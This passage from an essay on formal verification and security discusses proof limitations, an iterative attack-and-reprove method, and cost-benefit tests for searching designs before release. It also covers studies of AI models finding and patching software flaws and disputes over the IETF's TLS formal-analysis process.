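A security proof also depends on the verification tool being correct. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes Equifuzz, which tests commercial tools that chip designers use to check whether two designs are equivalent. Equifuzz generates a complicated design that is known to match a trivial one. If the tool reports that they differ, its counterexample often includes an incorrect output value for the complicated design. The tester then asks the tool to prove that the design produces this value, and the tool may "prove" the false statement. Equifuzz found several bugs in major products, which their makers have fixed,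 but Donaldson is not fully convinced that bugs in verification tools pose much danger in practice.

### Whether a guarantee about a model is worth having

Sceptics conclude from such cases that proving something about a model does not guarantee it for the real system. Herley and van Oorschot, whom Böhme quotes, argue that nobody can rigorously prove a real system safe from every attack. Böhme adds that we should generally assume that any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws.

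Proofs are still useful because they can greatly narrow down where the remaining flaws are likely to be. The three systems in the 2017 study each had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code and proof, but all the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in specifications, tools and connecting code that typically ran to only a few hundred lines. They built tests that concentrate on these parts and detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The tests would probably do worse on other systems, because the researchers designed them after studying the same bugs.

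In a message to a mailing list on system safety, titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected to comparing verified systems with ordinary ones. Jones wanted to know which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The 2017 study cannot show this, since it did not measure what testing with the same resources would have achieved.

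To use a proof to narrow the search for flaws, people must also be able to tell what it leaves out. In lean-zip, anyone could see that the archive reader had no theorems. The WPA2 proofs left out a single event, the installation of a key, in a protocol that people regarded as proved secure. Vanhoef and Piessens write that, given the proofs and the lack of earlier attacks, one might reasonably have assumed that the handshake was secure.

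### Using each flaw to improve the method

Böhme proposes treating a proof as one step in a repeated process. A successful attack on a verified system is a counterexample to the claim that the method made the system secure, so engineers should repair the method as well as the system. For formal verification, the process has four steps:

1. Prove that the system has the required properties, under stated assumptions.
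2. Attack the real system.
3. If an attack succeeds, change the properties, the assumptions or the verification tools until the formal model of the unrepaired system shows the flaw.
4. Repair the system, prove it secure again and return to step 2.

The history of WPA2 shows why step 3 should come before the repair. The properties proved in 2005 hold whether or not a phone can install a key twice, so repeating that proof after repairing the phone would not have shown that the repair worked. The 2020 model gives different results for the repaired and unrepaired versions.

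Böhme also recommends changing the method to catch the most general version of a flaw. The rule about repeated packet numbers does this because it applies no matter what causes the repetition. A rule against accepting message 3 twice would have missed the attack through sleep mode.

Böhme's proposal responds to an objection that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis raised in 1979. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because many people read it, use it and look for mistakes, and that proofs about programs would never get such attention. Böhme answers that attacks on the real system can take the place of these readers.

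Repeating the proof can take a lot of work. Donaldson notes that reverifying seL4 after developers added one feature took about a person-year. AI agents may reduce this work, since there is growing evidence that they are good at repairing proofs. A company under pressure to release a product may also be tempted to weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. *After Cheap Discovery* therefore recommends reviewing changes to a specification as carefully as changes to code.

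Some flaws are hard to generalize. A rule against the timing differences that Spectre exploits would not cover Meltdown, a related attack, and future processors may leak secrets in other ways. Böhme leaves developing methods for each step to other researchers, and does not test whether the process finds flaws faster than ordinary security work.

The process stops when nobody can find another attack, but that may only mean that nobody has tried hard enough. Böhme therefore suggests paying outsiders for the flaws they report. A large reward that remains unclaimed is some evidence that finding a flaw would cost more than the reward.

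## When and how to search before deployment

Böhme's process involves learning from attacks on systems already in use. An organisation can also search a design for flaws before release, as researchers did with a draft of TLS 1.3. Whether this is worth the effort depends largely on how much harm a flaw would do, and how hard it would be to repair, if nobody found it until after release.

### The cost of finding flaws late

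AI models now find flaws in finished software faster than people can check and repair them. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew that 629 of the flaws, about 12%, had been repaired.

That percentage overstates the backlog. Many of the reports were recent, some only two days old, and developers need time to respond. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. But many more reports may follow. The models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those reviewed. This human review limits how quickly Anthropic can report the rest.

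A published repair protects only the people who install it, and it can help attackers find the flaw in everyone else's copy. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview the repairs for 21 flaws in the core of Windows, but not the source code. The model built eight working attacks for about $2,000 each on average. It would have finished all eight before any device on a typical Windows update schedule received the repairs. To use them, criminals would still have to find targets and avoid detection.

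The repair may also be faulty. In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote patches for six recently disclosed flaws, each of which needed changes in several places.

| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without other significant changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaves in other ways | 20.1% |
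| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

When the models received only carefully checked guidance, 31% of their patches were clean fixes, compared with 15% when they received wrong information about the cause or the remedy.

These figures are rough. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that the two models graded the patches, including their own. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), points out that the grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time, and that the study did not measure how well human programmers would have done. It adds that 248 patches for one Linux flaw brought back a known bug, and the graders caught only 24 of them. The true share of clean fixes may therefore be even lower.

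Newer models may do better. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the study did not test Claude Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports steady progress on a different set of 63 flaws. An agent from 2025 had correctly patched 33 of them.

Most of the flaws whose details Anthropic has published are memory errors in code, which a model of a design would not reveal. The record is good evidence that late repair is slow, but it doesn't show how many flaws an early search would have prevented.

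### When a search is worth its cost

A simple test compares the cost of a search with the loss it should prevent on average. A search is worth doing if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the design has a flaw of the kind in question, *q* is the chance that the search exposes the flaw if it exists, *L* is the loss avoided by finding it early, and *C* is the cost of the search. If *p* is 20%, *q* is 50% and *L* is $10 million, the search is worth up to $1 million.

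All three inputs are guesses. Nobody has a count of sound and flawed designs from which to estimate *p*. The value of *q* depends on who builds the model, and the AI agents in Luu's experiment gained little from theirs. *L* could be the price of a small repair or a loss like Knight Capital's $460 million. Suppose a company thinks that *p* is between 5% and 40%, *q* between 20% and 60%, and *L* between $2 million and $50 million. The search is then worth between $20,000 and $12 million, which is too wide a range to help much with setting a budget.

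Working backwards from the break-even point is often easier. If a search costs $50,000 and could avoid a $10 million loss, it breaks even when *p* × *q* is 0.5%. An engineer who can't estimate *p* or *q* may still be confident that a new payment protocol has more than a 1 in 200 chance of containing a flaw that the search would find.

*L* should include only losses that other planned work would not prevent. If ordinary testing would catch the flaw before release 60% of the time, the search is worth about $400,000 instead of $1 million. A search is therefore most valuable for flaws that tests tend to miss, such as those that depend on timing.

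Finding a flaw late does the most harm when a system is hard to patch. Xiao and colleagues point to medical devices and industrial controls, which may have fixed maintenance periods or depend on one manufacturer for updates. The harm also grows when many systems share a design. According to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (Chong, Guttman and colleagues, 2016), formal methods were key to discovering FREAK, a 2015 flaw that affected about a third of the servers using TLS or its predecessor. A fast-acting system such as Knight's order router can do most of its damage before anyone works out how to stop it.

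The search also has to be able to find flaws. It has a good chance of finding them in a payment procedure or a locking scheme, which follow explicit rules, but almost no chance when the flaw depends on which sentences in an email an AI agent should obey, because nobody can write a specification for that.

A company may rationally decide not to search for flaws, even when the search would benefit its customers, because the customers would bear most of the loss from an attack. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* suggests that laws making developers liable for flawed software could change this decision.

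### A working procedure

Suppose a company is about to let software pay its suppliers. One program checks that the bank account on an invoice matches the supplier's registered account. A second program pays the invoice later, using the account number on the invoice at that time. The company could search this design as follows:

1. Choose the harm to exclude and write it as a rule. Here, the company must pay each invoice at most once, and only to the supplier's registered account.
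2. State the adversary. Suppose a thief has a supplier's password and can edit that supplier's invoices at any time, but can't alter the register or either program.
3. Build the smallest model that could show the harm. It needs one invoice, whose account number is either right or wrong, and three events: check, edit and pay. It can leave out dates and currencies.
4. Search the model. The check comes before the payment, so the edit can come first, second or last. If it comes first, the check fails. If it comes last, the money has already gone to the right account. If it comes second, the company pays the thief.
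5. Reproduce the counterexample in the real system. Staff can repeat the three events on a test copy with a dummy invoice. If the payment fails, the model may have left something out, such as a lock on invoices that have passed the check.
6. Repair the design. The first program could save the account number it checked, and the second could pay only that account.
7. Search again. With the repair, all three orders obey the rule.
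8. Recheck when the design changes. Suppose the company later makes the second program try again whenever the bank doesn't reply. If the model includes lost replies, the search finds a new counterexample, in which the bank makes the payment, its reply gets lost, and the program pays again.

The second search matters because a repair may block only the route that the counterexample used. In the 1Password study, more than a third of the patches graded as fixing the flaw had this weakness. For a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often escaped certain characters in the user's input so that the program would treat them as plain text, but left the unsafe component in place. Similarly, the paying company might stop suppliers from editing checked invoices on its website while its mobile app still allowed it. The second search would reveal this only if the formal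 model allowed edits from outside the website.

When a search finds nothing, engineers can test it by planting a known flaw and checking whether the search finds it, as the Signal researchers did. They should keep the model with the design documents so the next person to change the design can run the search again.

### How standards bodies use formal analysis

A flaw in a standard can end up in every product that follows it, so standards are worth searching early. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a procedure for deciding when a change to TLS needs formal analysis. *Proposal* (Connolly, 2024) suggested a panel of experts for this purpose, and *tls-fatt* (IETF TLS Working Group) describes how the panel now works.

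When the group responsible for TLS adopts a proposal, its chairs decide whether to consult the panel. They would probably consult it about a change to how TLS authenticates a server, but not about a change to the format of a log file. The panel normally has a month to reply. It may advise that no analysis is needed, or it may recommend updating a pen-and-paper proof or building a formal model with a particular tool. If someone does an analysis, the chairs ask the panel to review it during the group's final check of the proposal.

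The group does not have to follow the panel's advice or wait for it before starting work. The procedure also doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the analysis. The IETF slide deck *TLS FATT* lists "Getting Analysis Done" among the matters still under discussion.

*Extensions to TLS FATT Process* (Sardar, 2026) describes how this has worked in practice. One proposal went through with a small change and no formal analysis, after its author supplied everything the analysts had asked for. Another concerned attestation, in which a computer provides evidence about the software it is running. Formal analysis found vulnerabilities in that design, and a separate IETF group now works on the problem.

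Sardar, who carries out such analyses, also complains that analysts cannot contact the panel directly, and that one proposal seemed ready for its final check before the IETF had announced which panel member was responsible for it. Another version of the draft, IETF's *Extensions to TLS FATT Process* (2026), lists "Process not being followed" as a problem. Sardar is a party to these disputes, so other members may see them differently.

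The sharpest dispute concerns a proposal to let TLS use ML-KEM, the quantum-resistant algorithm in SymCrypt, without an older method alongside it. By Sardar's count, about 25 members opposed it. Sardar prefers a hybrid of the two methods, because an attacker would have to break both. If each method independently had a 10% chance of failing, the hybrid would have a 1% chance. Sardar has asked the chairs to have the panel review the proposal. *Clarification on the FATT Process* (Preuß Mattsson, 2026) quotes Joseph Salowey, one of the chairs, as saying that the chairs decide whether a document needs review. A formal analysis could show under what assumptions the hybrid stays secure when one method fails, but not whether the extra protection outweighs the hybrid's drawbacks.

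Sardar wants anyone who proposes a significant change to TLS to supply the reason for it, an adversary model, the security goals and a protocol diagram. A goal might be that nobody can alter message X unless key Y leaks. Sardar would treat any ambiguity in these items as an attack, which gives proposers a reason to be precise. A later version, *Proposed Document Template for TLS FATT* (Sardar, 2026), turns the idea into a template for such proposals.

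Practice varies between standards. Sardar mentions that another IETF group, LAKE, has formally analysed one of its key-exchange protocols, but researchers found the weakness in FIDO UAF only after the standard was in use. Brookings recommends that standards committees publish formal models instead of prose. Analysts would then not have to build their own model of each standard, and would have fewer ambiguities to resolve, such as the two that Nita-Rotaru's group found in SCTP.

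### Objections

Searching for one kind of flaw can take much less work than formal methods are reputed to need. Some famous projects do fit that reputation. The newsletter Computer Things describes the software for line 14 of the Paris metro, which took six years, 115,000 lines in a formal language called B, and two specially written compilers. In contrast, *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections* reports that researchers found a bug in Java's standard sorting method in an afternoon, by stating exactly a rule that the code was supposed to maintain and noticing that it did not always hold. Extensive testing had missed the bug, and the smallest input that triggers it has more than 67 million items. Those researchers were experts, so most teams would need longer. The few weeks that Anthropic and Theorem spent on 123 libraries suggest that full proofs are also starting to take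 less time.

Money can't immediately solve the shortage of experts. Sardar notes that the formal-methods community is small, that few of its members know TLS well, and that the tools are hard to learn. Designers can do part of the work themselves, because stating the adversary and the goals takes more knowledge of the design than of logic. AI agents can write models and proofs, but they also produce weak or wrong specifications, so someone who understands the system still has to review their work.

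A successful proof can also make people careless. *The HACMS program*, a paper on a US military research programme, warns that "the results only apply if the assumptions are satisfied", and WPA2 shows what can happen when people forget this. The best protection is to publish the assumptions with the result and then attack the real system. In the programme's test of a helicopter, according to Brookings, expert hackers repeatedly tried and failed to take over the flight-control software. This exercise tested the real software, though it can't rule out every attack.

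Finally, a counterexample can serve as instructions for an attack, so publishing one may help criminals. This matters little before release, because developers can change the design before anyone depends on it. If a system is already in use, researchers can tell its developers first and publish later. Anthropic initially publishes only a fingerprint of each finding, computed with a version of SHA-3, so that outsiders can later check the full details against it. Secrecy doesn't always work, because a repair can reveal the flaw, as Xiao and colleagues found, and attackers can search any published standard themselves.

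### Expert opinion in 2016 and 2026

In 2016, Chong and colleagues reported on a November 2015 workshop that the US National Science Foundation held with 44 people from universities, industry and government. They called formal methods "the only reliable way to achieve security and privacy in computer systems" and predicted that these methods would have an enormous effect in the coming years. They also acknowledged that a model can rule out only the security gaps it can express. They listed several open problems, including providing guarantees for whole systems, making tools compatible, and fitting formal methods into ordinary industrial practice.

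Joe Kiniry of Galois, a company that sells formal verification, was more cautious in 2016. Galois' *IEEE Computer Society* quotes him as saying that most researchers still worked on foundations, though a growing group looked for practical uses. Brookings reported in about 2020 that Amazon and Microsoft had dedicated teams, but that full verification was still far from a standard tool for the average developer. The article praises work by Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft, which all fund Brookings.

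By 2026, the argument had shifted to AI. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla used AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois argues that patching can't keep up with attackers, who can use similar models, and that AI can now make proofs affordable. It concedes that proofs had often been too expensive and that the tools are still fragmented.

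The evidence supports the claim about cost better than the rest. One challenge from the 2016 workshop was to develop a secure messaging system, and ten years later AI agents verified Signal's core protections in four weeks. But that proof does not cover the whole app, so whole-system guarantees remain a problem. Galois also says that proving a system correct "becomes the last patch you need". This goes too far, because researchers have found flaws around verified code and in the assumptions behind proofs. Sardar's view that formal analysis should complement other methods fits the record better.

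Xiao and colleagues agree with Galois that developers should reduce the number of bugs instead of relying on faster patches. But they recommend programming languages that prevent memory errors and defences that block whole classes of attack, neither of which requires a proof about each program. For memory errors, which make up most of Anthropic's published findings, these measures may well take less work than proofs. They would not stop the payment software from paying the thief, because that flaw is in the order of events.
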